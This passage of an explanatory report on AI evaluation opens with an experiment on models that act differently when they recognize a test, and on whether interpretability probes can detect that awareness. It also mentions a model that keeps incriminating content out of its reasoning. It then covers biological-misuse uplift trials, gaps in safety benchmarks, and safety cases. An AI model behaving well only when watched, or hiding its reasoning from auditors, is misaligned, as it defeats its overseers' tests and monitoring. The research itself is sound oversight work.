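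The model mostly behaved as intended. It used the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, when told only that it belonged to the invented family. When the researchers also told it it was not being evaluated, the rate fell to 0.1%. On HarmBench's harmful requests, the rate was 5.0%, but it rose to 94.3% when they told the model that this was an evaluation.

The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They built the tools on the original Qwen model, so the tools had no information about the symbol's new meaning. The table shows the AUROC for the best version of each tool just before the model began to reason:

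| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (evaluation awareness) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (evaluation awareness) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

No tool worked reliably on all four sets, and none was clearly better than guessing on Triggers. These results somewhat overstate the tools' performance, because the researchers chose the best of several versions after seeing the scores. The BBH results are also hard to interpret, since the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97.

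One of the weaker probes had an AUROC of 0.48 on WildChat prompts, no better than guessing. Yet steering along the same direction raised the rate of the symbol from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.9%. Successfully steering a behavior through an internal representation therefore doesn't show that the representation can be used to detect that behavior.

However, the symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared mostly in response to quiz-like questions, and much less often when the original model had suspected that a harmful request was a test. The experiment could therefore have counted a tool's correct detection of that suspicion as an error. The tools might also have done better if the researchers had built them on the retrained model. The results are good evidence that developers should validate such tools before relying on them, but they don't show that hidden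 awareness is undetectable.

Earlier experiments planted other properties, including the hidden objectives that Marks and colleagues studied in 2025. A hidden objective is the same in every conversation, so auditors can combine clues from many of them. But evaluation awareness varies from prompt to prompt, and a tool has to judge each one correctly. A tool that can find a hidden objective may therefore still fail to detect evaluation awareness.

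### Whether internal evidence can provide assurance

Evidence from model internals could address a weakness of behavioral tests. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test would pass every test it recognized, so running more tests might not expose it. Interpretability could in principle reveal this without waiting for the model to misbehave. Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable substitute for examining internals. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and concluded that auditors need techniques that examine more than that reasoning.

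One objection to probes is that they can miss problems. A probe for evaluation awareness can't detect a harmful tendency that has nothing to do with being tested, and researchers can build probes only for concepts they have thought of. Researchers also read activations only in the scenarios they choose to run, so if none of those brings out a problem, the activations may look normal too. AISI acknowledges a similar gap in its Astra test, which it based on past incidents. Help Net Security quotes the institute as saying that a full assessment also requires finding failures that have not occurred in earlier models.

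The lack of ground truth is harder to overcome. Ulurmak and Kurban want researchers to validate internal indicators before anyone treats them as safety metrics. Researchers can do this by testing the indicators on behaviors planted in a model. But a model may represent a planted behavior differently from one that arose by itself, so a tool that finds planted behaviors could miss others.

These objections apply mainly to reassuring results. If a probe suggests that a model behaves well only because it has recognized a test, and steering confirms this, a developer has good reason to distrust the model's test scores. The developer learns much less if the probe finds nothing. It is therefore easier to use internal evidence to overturn a favorable behavioral result than to replace one.

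Anthropic uses interpretability alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

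## Biological misuse: one risk measured by several methods

Evaluators have used most of the methods described so far to study the risk that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. Each method measures something different and none measures the risk itself, so two results that seem to conflict can both be right. For example, language models beat virologists on a written test, but novices with access to models did no better at a series of laboratory tasks than novices who had only the internet.

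### Three early evaluations

Dow and colleagues applied their seven design dimensions to early evaluations by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and RAND, an American research institute:

| Dimension | RAND | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Computer lab | Computer lab | Computer lab |
| Task | Open-ended, subjective | Open-ended, objective | Open-ended, subjective |
| Source of inputs | Human subjects | Human subjects | Human evaluators |
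| Interaction | Repeated exchanges | Repeated exchanges | Single turn |
| Duration | More than one session | One session | One session |
| Metric | Relative feasibility | Relative performance | Incidence |
| Scoring | Human experts | Human experts | Human experts |

RAND and OpenAI compared people who had AI and the internet with people who had only the internet. Google DeepMind's evaluators worked with experts to write adversarial prompts, then counted how often the model gave problematic answers. Dow and colleagues think the RAND and OpenAI designs fit better with the US government's concern that AI makes attacks easier for people. Google DeepMind's design may test the model more directly, because differences between participants don't affect the result.

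The metrics can also give different impressions of the same model. If 10% of its answers contain dangerous information that a search engine would also have supplied, an incidence metric will show a problem, but a relative metric will show little or no effect. All three evaluations took place at computers, so none could show whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory.

### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks about laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Random guessing would therefore succeed 0.1% to 6% of the time, depending on the number of statements.

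The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the AI company Reflection, gives results from November 2026 for 13 open models, whose weights anyone can download. Reflection used the 107 questions that don't require images, on which human experts had scored 21.1%. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Inkling 1T 55.5%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, 52%. Because there are so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the order of the leading models means little. But their lead over the experts is much too large to be due to chance.

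On other tests in the same report, Beam ranked first for knowledge about human pathogens, with 61%, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. It ranked second on BioTIER, a test of refusals, because it declined 64.6% of high-risk requests. A regulator who saw only one of these results could consider Beam either one of the most dangerous of the 13 models or one of the safest, depending on the test. For an open model, the knowledge test may be the better guide to the worst case, since users can retrain the model to refuse less.

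### Novices at a computer

A model's knowledge matters for this risk only if people can use it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks. Some novices could use several mid-2025 models, while others had only the internet. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without and 22.2% for experts who could use any resource except language models or colleagues.

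The paper's main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times "more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times. The effect is still large, but only ten people took the written tests, alternating between working with and without models. The study is therefore better evidence about these questions than about how much different kinds of people would benefit.

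Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse, but this is too strong because participants may not have encountered any safeguards. The VCT, for example, excludes the explicitly hazardous material that a model would be most likely to refuse to discuss.

Planning an attack is harder than answering questions. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter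 safety measures to Claude Opus 4.

Reflection ran a similar trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. They had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus, using either Beam or a rival open model, Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support this conclusion, partly because it had no internet-only group. The low scores suggest that most novices would make little or no progress in five hours, but an attack may take only one person who does unusually well. One high score among ten people is compatible with a true share of high scorers between 0.3% and 45%.

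### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. The 153 participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that represent parts of virus production. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training and a general description of each goal.

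The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore doesn't show a large benefit, but the result is compatible with models making success anywhere from much less likely to more than twice as likely.

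The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rate without models, 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17.5%).

The researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%. This is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no benefit. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, so it is less convincing than a preregistered result.

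Other results also suggest some benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but these results depend on one another, since anyone who reached a late step had already completed the earlier ones.

The trial ran from June to August 2025. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. Even a precise result would therefore provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

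### Absolute and relative uplift

Different organizations use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while AISI uses it for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. Even when researchers agree that they are comparing people with and without AI, they can express the result in two ways:

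relative uplift = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

absolute uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Suppose 1,000 people attempt each of two tasks, and AI raises the success rate from 1% to 3% on the first and from 20% to 40% on the second. The first task has the higher relative uplift (threefold compared with twofold). But its absolute uplift is only 2 percentage points, or 20 more successes, compared with 20 points, or 200 more successes, on the second. To estimate the number of additional attacks, a security agency needs the absolute uplift and the number of people who would try.

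Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend the ratio as the main measure of harmful capability uplift, because it is easy to understand and has no units. The studies by Zhang and Hong show how much both measures vary with the task:

| Study and task | Without models | With models | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang: VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 |
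| Zhang: human pathogen test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 |
| Zhang: long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.92 | −4.8 |
| Hong: cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 13.5 |
| Hong: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 |

Vaccaro and colleagues give a relative uplift of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. By that standard, the VCT result is a concern. The laboratory trial is good evidence against an effect that large under its conditions, since the interval for the core tasks ends at 2.62. But the trial doesn't rule out a doubling, so it would not reassure a regulator who would worry about an effect of that size.

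Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test for claims of safety. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would be acceptable, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. A statistically nonsignificant result alone doesn't meet this standard.

The ratio becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has given people a new capability, which calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That makes sense if the task is impossible without AI, but a small trial can produce an infinite ratio by chance. Suppose each group has 50 people and only one person succeeds. Even if AI made no difference, there would be a 50% chance that this person was in the AI group. Researchers should therefore report the number of successes as well as the ratio.

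Because ratios have no units, they can also make different studies look more comparable than they are. If graders give a plan 10 points without AI and 30 with it, the ratio is 3. If they also gave every plan another 20 points for a clear layout, the ratio would fall to 1.67, even though AI had helped just as much.

### What forecasters expected

Trials measure only part of the risk, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the rest. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030,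 but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

A later survey by the institute asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the median predictions with the results:

| Group | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
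| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The respondents overestimated how well the novices would do and expected models to help much more than they did. The virologists were the least accurate, though this could be partly chance because there were only 17 of them. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who took a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents estimated that the risk would be 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 5% without models and 25% with them.

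Experts' risk estimates may change less than these conditional forecasts imply once the condition is met. Experts in the first survey said the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists, but the median in the later survey started at 0.3%, even though o3 had already passed that test. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys had different respondents and defined an outbreak slightly differently.

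### What developers concluded in 2026

Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or use known weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and its assessment focuses on whether a model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. A model could cross the first threshold by explaining published science well and still be far from the second.

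In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that they did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion on both thresholds for Claude Opus 5 in July. It thought the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but was uncertain.

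Outside reviewers questioned whether the CB-2 tests were up to date. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, says that the newest automated CB-2 evaluation the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, before the release of Mythos 5. They encouraged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside organizations, run larger studies with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

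Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that Beam adds no material risk compared with similar open models. Anthropic used the word in a different sense for Sonnet 5. Comparison with similar models is relevant to a company deciding whether to release one more open model, but a series of such decisions could still add up to a large increase in risk. If each new model were 10% more helpful to attackers than the last, every release might look immaterial, yet the tenth would be about 2.6 times as helpful as the model before the first.

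### Why the results disagree

One explanation for the weak laboratory results is that the work requires tacit skill, which people acquire through practice and can't easily learn from text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things. But researchers had expected cell culture to depend heavily on tacit skill, and more than half of the novices without AI models succeeded at it.

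Hong and colleagues also found that models frequently recommended the wrong materials for another of the core tasks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and likewise found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. It concludes that tacit skill was not the only barrier, and reports that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

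Both articles come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that also develops several of the benchmarks mentioned above. Their case against relying on inexperience as a safeguard is persuasive, but better advice will not necessarily raise success rates by as much. In the medical trial described earlier, the models almost always identified a relevant condition when working alone, but people using them usually did not.

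Expertise affects how much of a model's knowledge people can use. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, but a novice in a laboratory may not know what has gone wrong or what to ask. Even when novices were given the benchmark questions, they often got less from the models than the models could provide. On a molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%.

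The choice of task matters too. Novices with models did no better than those without on Zhang's long virology task, perhaps because both groups received the key scientific paper, so neither had to find it. The laboratory trial supplied the equipment and materials, so it couldn't measure whether AI would help someone obtain them.

Better elicitation might have increased the effect in the laboratory. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image. Those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. However, people who were struggling may have asked for more help, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from better use.

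Repeating the trial with newer models would help separate these explanations. Forecasters expect 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. If the success rate without models stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with models, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Researchers could reduce that number by giving participants more time or choosing tasks that more novices can finish, but easier tasks would be less like the work an attacker would have to do.

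## What surveys of existing evaluations show is missing

Evaluators have studied biological misuse with nearly every method available, but many other risks have received far less attention. Researchers identify these neglected risks by collecting published evaluations and sorting them by risk, type of output tested and how far they take users and society into account.

### The state of testing in 2023

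Rauh and colleagues provide a detailed baseline for the end of 2023. They searched academic databases and the websites of AI policy organizations, read the documentation of major commercial models, followed citations and invited submissions through an online form. They accepted English-language papers and reports that appeared between January 2018 and December 15, 2023, and gave results for a generative AI system. This produced more than 200 evaluations, which they sorted into six risk areas:

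| Risk area | Example |
|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | An image generator shows only Christian churches when asked for "a house of worship" |
| Misinformation | A fake image leads news outlets to report an explosion |
| Information and safety | A model leaks private images from its training data |
| Malicious use | Criminals make deepfake images cheaply and in bulk |
| Human autonomy and integrity | A trusted chatbot nudges a user into unsafe behavior |
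| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Companies underpay the people who label training data |

Most of the evaluations tested only text. Four tested audio, and none tested video. Systems that generated convincing speech and music already existed, but Rauh and colleagues suggest that language models became popular first and attracted more research. As an example of an untested problem, they describe a speech generator that produces some dialects badly because its training recordings contain few people who speak them. Researchers had documented this problem in speech recognition, but nobody had a tool to test for it in generative systems.

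Testing each kind of output separately would not be enough either, because it could miss harm that comes from combining them. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless under a picture of a skunk but may be harassment under a picture of a group of people. Real footage of a military exercise becomes misinformation if someone adds invented commentary about an invasion.

Coverage was thinnest for human autonomy, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Representation and toxicity had 95 evaluations, but Rauh and colleagues consider even this area poorly covered. They report that 23% of the 95 measure bias through associations between gender and occupation, though a footnote puts the number at 21, which is 22%. Fifteen of those 21 also cover other groups or stereotypes, so only six, or about 6% of the 95, are limited to gender and occupation. Better evidence of narrow testing is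 that several other discrimination tests consider only skin color or binary gender, and few tests cover age, disability, religion, nationality or social class.

### How many evaluations study people

The third gap was context. Most evaluations examined a model's outputs in isolation, and few studied its users or its effects on society. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, put 85.6% of evaluations at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic impact layer. CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks* reverses the last two figures, giving 5.3% for human interaction and 9.1% for systemic impact.

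CREST almost certainly swapped the figures, because it cites the 2023 paper that Weidinger and Isaac co-wrote and were summarizing, and their chart gives each layer's share. The shares describe an earlier version of the survey, which ended in October 2023, and should not be quoted as results of the 2024 paper.

The imbalance partly reflects who publishes. Companies usually announce a new model with capability results. Outsiders can test the model's answers through its public interface, but rarely get access to its training data or filters. Weidinger and Isaac think model developers are best placed to test capabilities, while companies that build applications can study users and outside groups can study wider effects. If developers publish more than the others, capability tests will dominate the literature.

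Ibrahim and colleagues found that evaluations with human participants or several turns of conversation tended to be red teaming, which assumes that the user means harm. Ordinary users, who are far more numerous, therefore received even less attention.

### What safety benchmarks leave out

Yu and colleagues looked more closely at one method. They sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well researchers already understood the risks being tested:

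| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | 170 | Bias, tested with fixed templates |
| Anticipated but poorly understood | 33 | New attacks found by automated search |
| Documented elsewhere but rarely treated as a safety risk | 5 | Errors on data unlike the training data |
| Unforeseen | 2 | Models copying one another when they interact |

The first row contains 81% of the benchmarks. A benchmark needs a scoring rule, and it is hard to write one for a failure nobody has imagined, so this percentage is less alarming than it sounds. It would be much more worrying for red teaming. The third row is harder to excuse, since researchers already know about these problems and could write tests for them.

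Most of the benchmarks also treat all failures as equally bad, since 166 rely mainly or only on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the researchers' judgment, let a model assign the levels, or give no reason for them.

Yu and colleagues show why severity matters with a rough estimate of what copyright failures in GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized platform:

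expected yearly cost = failure rate × share of risky queries × share of failures that lead to legal action × queries per year × average damages

Multiplying their figures of 0.6%, 1%, 0.2%, 3.6 million and $31,591 gives a cost of about $13,600 a year. They also consider damages of $2.9 million, which would raise the cost to about $1.25 million with the same benchmark failure rate of 0.6%. Several of the other inputs are little more than informed guesses, so the result is useful as an illustration but not a forecast.

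The survey also found that in 143 of the benchmarks, each test is a single, isolated exchange. Nearly all the benchmarks (198) acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer rather than by calculating it. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

### Why few evaluations need not mean poor coverage

Rauh and colleagues warn that the number of evaluations alone can't show how well a risk is covered. They did not check the quality of the evaluations they included, and they counted each dataset with a metric, red-teaming exercise or study with human participants as one evaluation. Two bias benchmarks that rank the same models in opposite orders would therefore count for twice as much as a large randomized trial.

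Different risks also need different numbers of tests. One sound method for measuring a data center's electricity use might be enough for many purposes, but 50 bias tests could still leave out most of the groups a system might treat unfairly.

Percentages can be even more misleading than counts. If researchers doubled the number of capability evaluations and changed nothing else, the capability share would rise from 85.6% to 92.2%. The context gap would appear to have widened, even though users would be just as well studied as before.

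The results also depend on how the researchers search. For the October 2023 version, Weidinger and colleagues listed evaluations that they and their reviewers already knew about. They found 83 evaluations of representation, 14 of which measured associations between gender and occupation. The later version added a systematic search and found 95, including 21 on gender and occupation. The count of gender-and-occupation tests rose by half in about two months, more likely because the method changed than because researchers produced many new tests. The earlier version also listed information and safety harms among the three least covered areas, while the later one lists malicious use instead.

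A survey's categories can also hide a gap. In 2023, the short definition of harm to human autonomy included AI systems "circumventing meaningful human control", which would cover an agent that attacks outsiders without being asked. The 2024 definition instead mentions human agency, self-determination and psychological vulnerabilities. The collection may still include tests for unprompted attacks by agents, but if it didn't, someone who looked only at the six headings could easily miss their absence.

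The survey also leaves out unpublished evaluations. A company may have tested its speech generator on a dozen dialects and kept the results to itself, so a hospital choosing a voice assistant can't use them. Because the survey is restricted to English, it would also miss a safety test described only in Korean. It is therefore a poor guide to how well evaluators cover other languages.

A count of zero is more informative. If a thorough search finds no test for a risk in generated video, a developer will probably have to build one. The developer may still be able to adapt existing work. For example, researchers had already developed ways to detect hate speech in online videos, but Rauh and colleagues left these out because nobody had applied them to generative AI.

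### Gaps that have narrowed

Rauh and colleagues published their survey in October 2024, ten months after their search ended. The clearest progress since then has been at the human interaction layer. The trials described earlier have measured how chatbots affect medical decisions, loneliness, political opinions and laboratory work, and some had more than a thousand participants. The gap has narrowed for these subjects, but the overall share of such studies may not have risen, because developers have also released many new capability tests.

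Malicious use, particularly for cyberattacks and biological weapons, has also received much more attention. Evaluators now test agents in simulated company networks, hold public competitions to hijack them, and check whether they attack outsiders on their own initiative. Few of these methods would fit the single-exchange format that most safety benchmarks still use.

Progress on audio is more limited. The two studies of ChatGPT's voice mode described earlier were about emotional effects. A system could do well in such studies and still speak some dialects badly, so the gap that Rauh and colleagues described may remain. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, CREST still listed evaluation of systems that handle several kinds of media, and of harms from interaction, as significant gaps.

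Developers' bias testing also looks narrow because they rely on BBQ. Researchers may have written better tests since 2023, but these do little for the public if developers don't report results on them.

Regulation will probably influence which gaps close next. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI identifies four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes the safety benchmarks for such risks as still in development. "Systemic" means something different here than in the three-layer framework, so a company could test for all four risks without learning how its model affects jobs or how much water it uses.

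### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Evaluators can't fill every gap at once, and they disagree about whether to prioritize harms that people already suffer or catastrophes that have not happened. For catastrophes, Google DeepMind (2023) proposed that the AI community should treat a system as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it behaved in ways its developers did not intend. To release such a system, a developer would have to demonstrate an unusually high standard of safety.

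The case for this priority is that society can't wait for a catastrophe to learn about it. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, users complain and the developer can correct it. An engineered epidemic might kill a great many people before anyone could respond. Even a small change in the probability of such an event can therefore outweigh many everyday harms. In the first biosecurity forecast in the previous section, AI that matched top virologists added 1.2 percentage points to the estimated probability of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Taken at face value, that would mean at least 1,200 additional expected deaths in one year.

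But such calculations are fragile. The later survey showed no such increase, which would put additional deaths close to zero. People who put present harms first can fairly say that concern about discrimination, fraud and bad medical advice doesn't depend on estimates like these. For these harms, evaluators can also compare test results with what happens to real users and correct the tests that predict badly, which they can hardly do for a catastrophe.

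Expected deaths also leave out who bears the harm. A hiring tool that rejects disabled applicants may add little to a worldwide total but seriously harm the people it rejects. Rauh and colleagues argue that choosing what to evaluate is always a value judgment, and that developers should not make it alone. Yu and colleagues cite the history of fairness research as a warning. Simple metrics satisfied researchers, businesses, advocates and journalists, but they narrowed the debate to technical questions and left basic issues of justice neglected.

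The two sides overlap. Manipulation, for example, is on the EU's list of systemic risks and is also an everyday concern for people who grow attached to a chatbot, so the same persuasion trial can inform both debates.

The choice of what to evaluate next should depend on whether the result could change a decision, not only on the size of the risk. Several open models already score far above human experts on virology questions, so another written test would probably add little. A first test of how a speech generator handles dialects could lead a company to fix its product within weeks. But a larger repeat of the laboratory trial might be more useful than either, because it could settle whether current models give novices substantial practical help.

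The Joint Research Centre recommends a tiered approach that combines triggers based on capability with safety benchmarks, and reserves the more rigorous and costly evaluations for some models. This makes sense for risks that grow with capability, such as cyberattacks, but is less suitable for many social harms. A small, cheap model that screens job applicants can discriminate just as much as a leading one.

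### Reuse, transcription and automated tests

Rauh and colleagues propose several quick ways to widen coverage and acknowledge their drawbacks. The quickest is to reuse an existing test, which appeals to developers with tight deadlines. However, a narrow measure can stop making sense in a new setting, as happened with Winogender and WinoBias. A safer method is to model a new test on the old one. For example, researchers who know how to compare speech recognition across dialects could borrow the list of dialects and the sampling plan, then ask native speakers to rate the generated speech.

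Evaluators can also turn images, audio or video into text and apply a text-based test. Software can transcribe speech, caption a picture or split a video into still images. This helps catch explicit content, such as spoken instructions for violence. But a transcript usually omits tone, so a sarcastic remark may look sincere. It also won't show that a recording imitates a real person's voice, even if the imitation is what makes the recording harmful.

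Transcription errors can make unbiased outputs look biased or hide a real bias. Rauh and colleagues cite a captioning system that tended to describe people on motorcycles as male. Suppose that half the motorcyclists in a set of generated images are women and the captioning software labels 30% of those women as men. The captions would describe only 35% of the motorcyclists as women, and an evaluator would report a bias that the images don't have. If the developer adjusted the generator until the captions showed an even split, about 71% of the motorcyclists in the images would be women. Evaluators should have people check a sample of the original images before they trust the captions.

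Language models can also write test prompts and score the answers. This makes it easy to cover a new risk or change a definition, and it spares human raters from reading disturbing material. It can sometimes reveal unforeseen failures too. Yu and colleagues credit tests written by a language model with finding new ways for models to fail, which few of the evaluations in their survey did.

Automatic scoring is less reliable when the harm is subtle. In Yu and colleagues' test of teenage mental-health scenarios, the model judge agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 answers. With so few answers, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 88%. Most disagreements arose where the expert had inferred an unstated meaning, which is an important skill when a teenager hints at suicide.

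Automated tests also do little to close the context gap. They work best for detecting unsafe outputs, and running more prompts won't show how a product changes a workplace. Rauh and colleagues recommend studying such effects with established methods from other fields, such as following the same users over months, interviewing them or observing them at work. When nobody yet knows how people will use a general-purpose model, evaluators can map the steps of a few likely high-risk uses and test those first, then check these expected uses against actual use after release.

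These methods are well tested but slow, and they require people whom AI companies have not traditionally hired. Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2025 that case-by-case evaluation rarely scales. Researchers can't simply rerun a study of one hospital on every new model, so funders will have to choose a small number of settings where mistakes would matter most.

Some gaps may be better left open. To compare how a system treats different groups, evaluators often need data about ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, and a leak of that data could endanger the people it describes. Testing can also force fluid identities into fixed categories. Rauh and colleagues note that some communities may not want to take part because the work is a burden or because they would have to accept being monitored.

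## How evidence is combined for deployment decisions

A hospital can't decide whether to use an AI tool from a failure rate alone. A rate of 0.5% may be acceptable if a doctor checks every output, but not if the tool writes directly to patients. For assurance, the hospital also has to specify how staff will use the tool and how much risk it will accept, then argue from the evidence that the tool meets that standard in that use. Weidinger and colleagues note that leaderboards, benchmarks and audits can't provide assurance about how a system will perform in different fields or for different groups of users.

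### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool to draft discharge letters for adults on its general wards, and a doctor will read and sign each letter. The main claim of the safety case might be that at most 1 in 1,000 signed letters will contain a dangerous medication error made by the tool. The hospital has to choose this limit itself, perhaps based on how often doctors make such errors in the letters they write now.

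An error reaches a patient only if the tool makes it and the doctor misses it:

error rate in signed letters = error rate in drafts × share of errors that doctors miss

The main claim therefore depends on two sub-claims, each with its own evidence. The results here are invented:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of drafts contain a dangerous error | Pharmacists check 300 drafts based on past patients' records | No errors, so the 95% upper bound is 1.0% |
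| Doctors miss at most 10% of the errors | Researchers plant 100 errors in practice letters | Doctors miss 4, so the 95% upper bound is 8.9% |

Multiplying 1% by 10% gives the limit of 1 in 1,000. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the hospital can be only 90% confident that both hold. It would need more tests to be 95% confident in the main claim.

The argument also assumes that future patients will resemble past ones and that the supplier will not change the model. Its most doubtful assumption is that doctors notice the tool's own errors as often as planted ones. A researcher might plant a dose that is ten times too high, while the tool might leave out a drug that the patient should keep taking, which is much harder to notice. Doctors may also check less carefully after reading hundreds of correct letters.

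A good safety case includes a list, written in advance, of findings that would invalidate it. If doctors began missing half the errors, the bound would rise to 5 in 1,000, five times the limit. The hospital could repeat the planted-error exercise every few months and agree beforehand to suspend the tool if doctors missed too many. The safety case would also no longer apply if the children's ward started using the tool, even if nothing had gone wrong.

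### Tests that share a weakness

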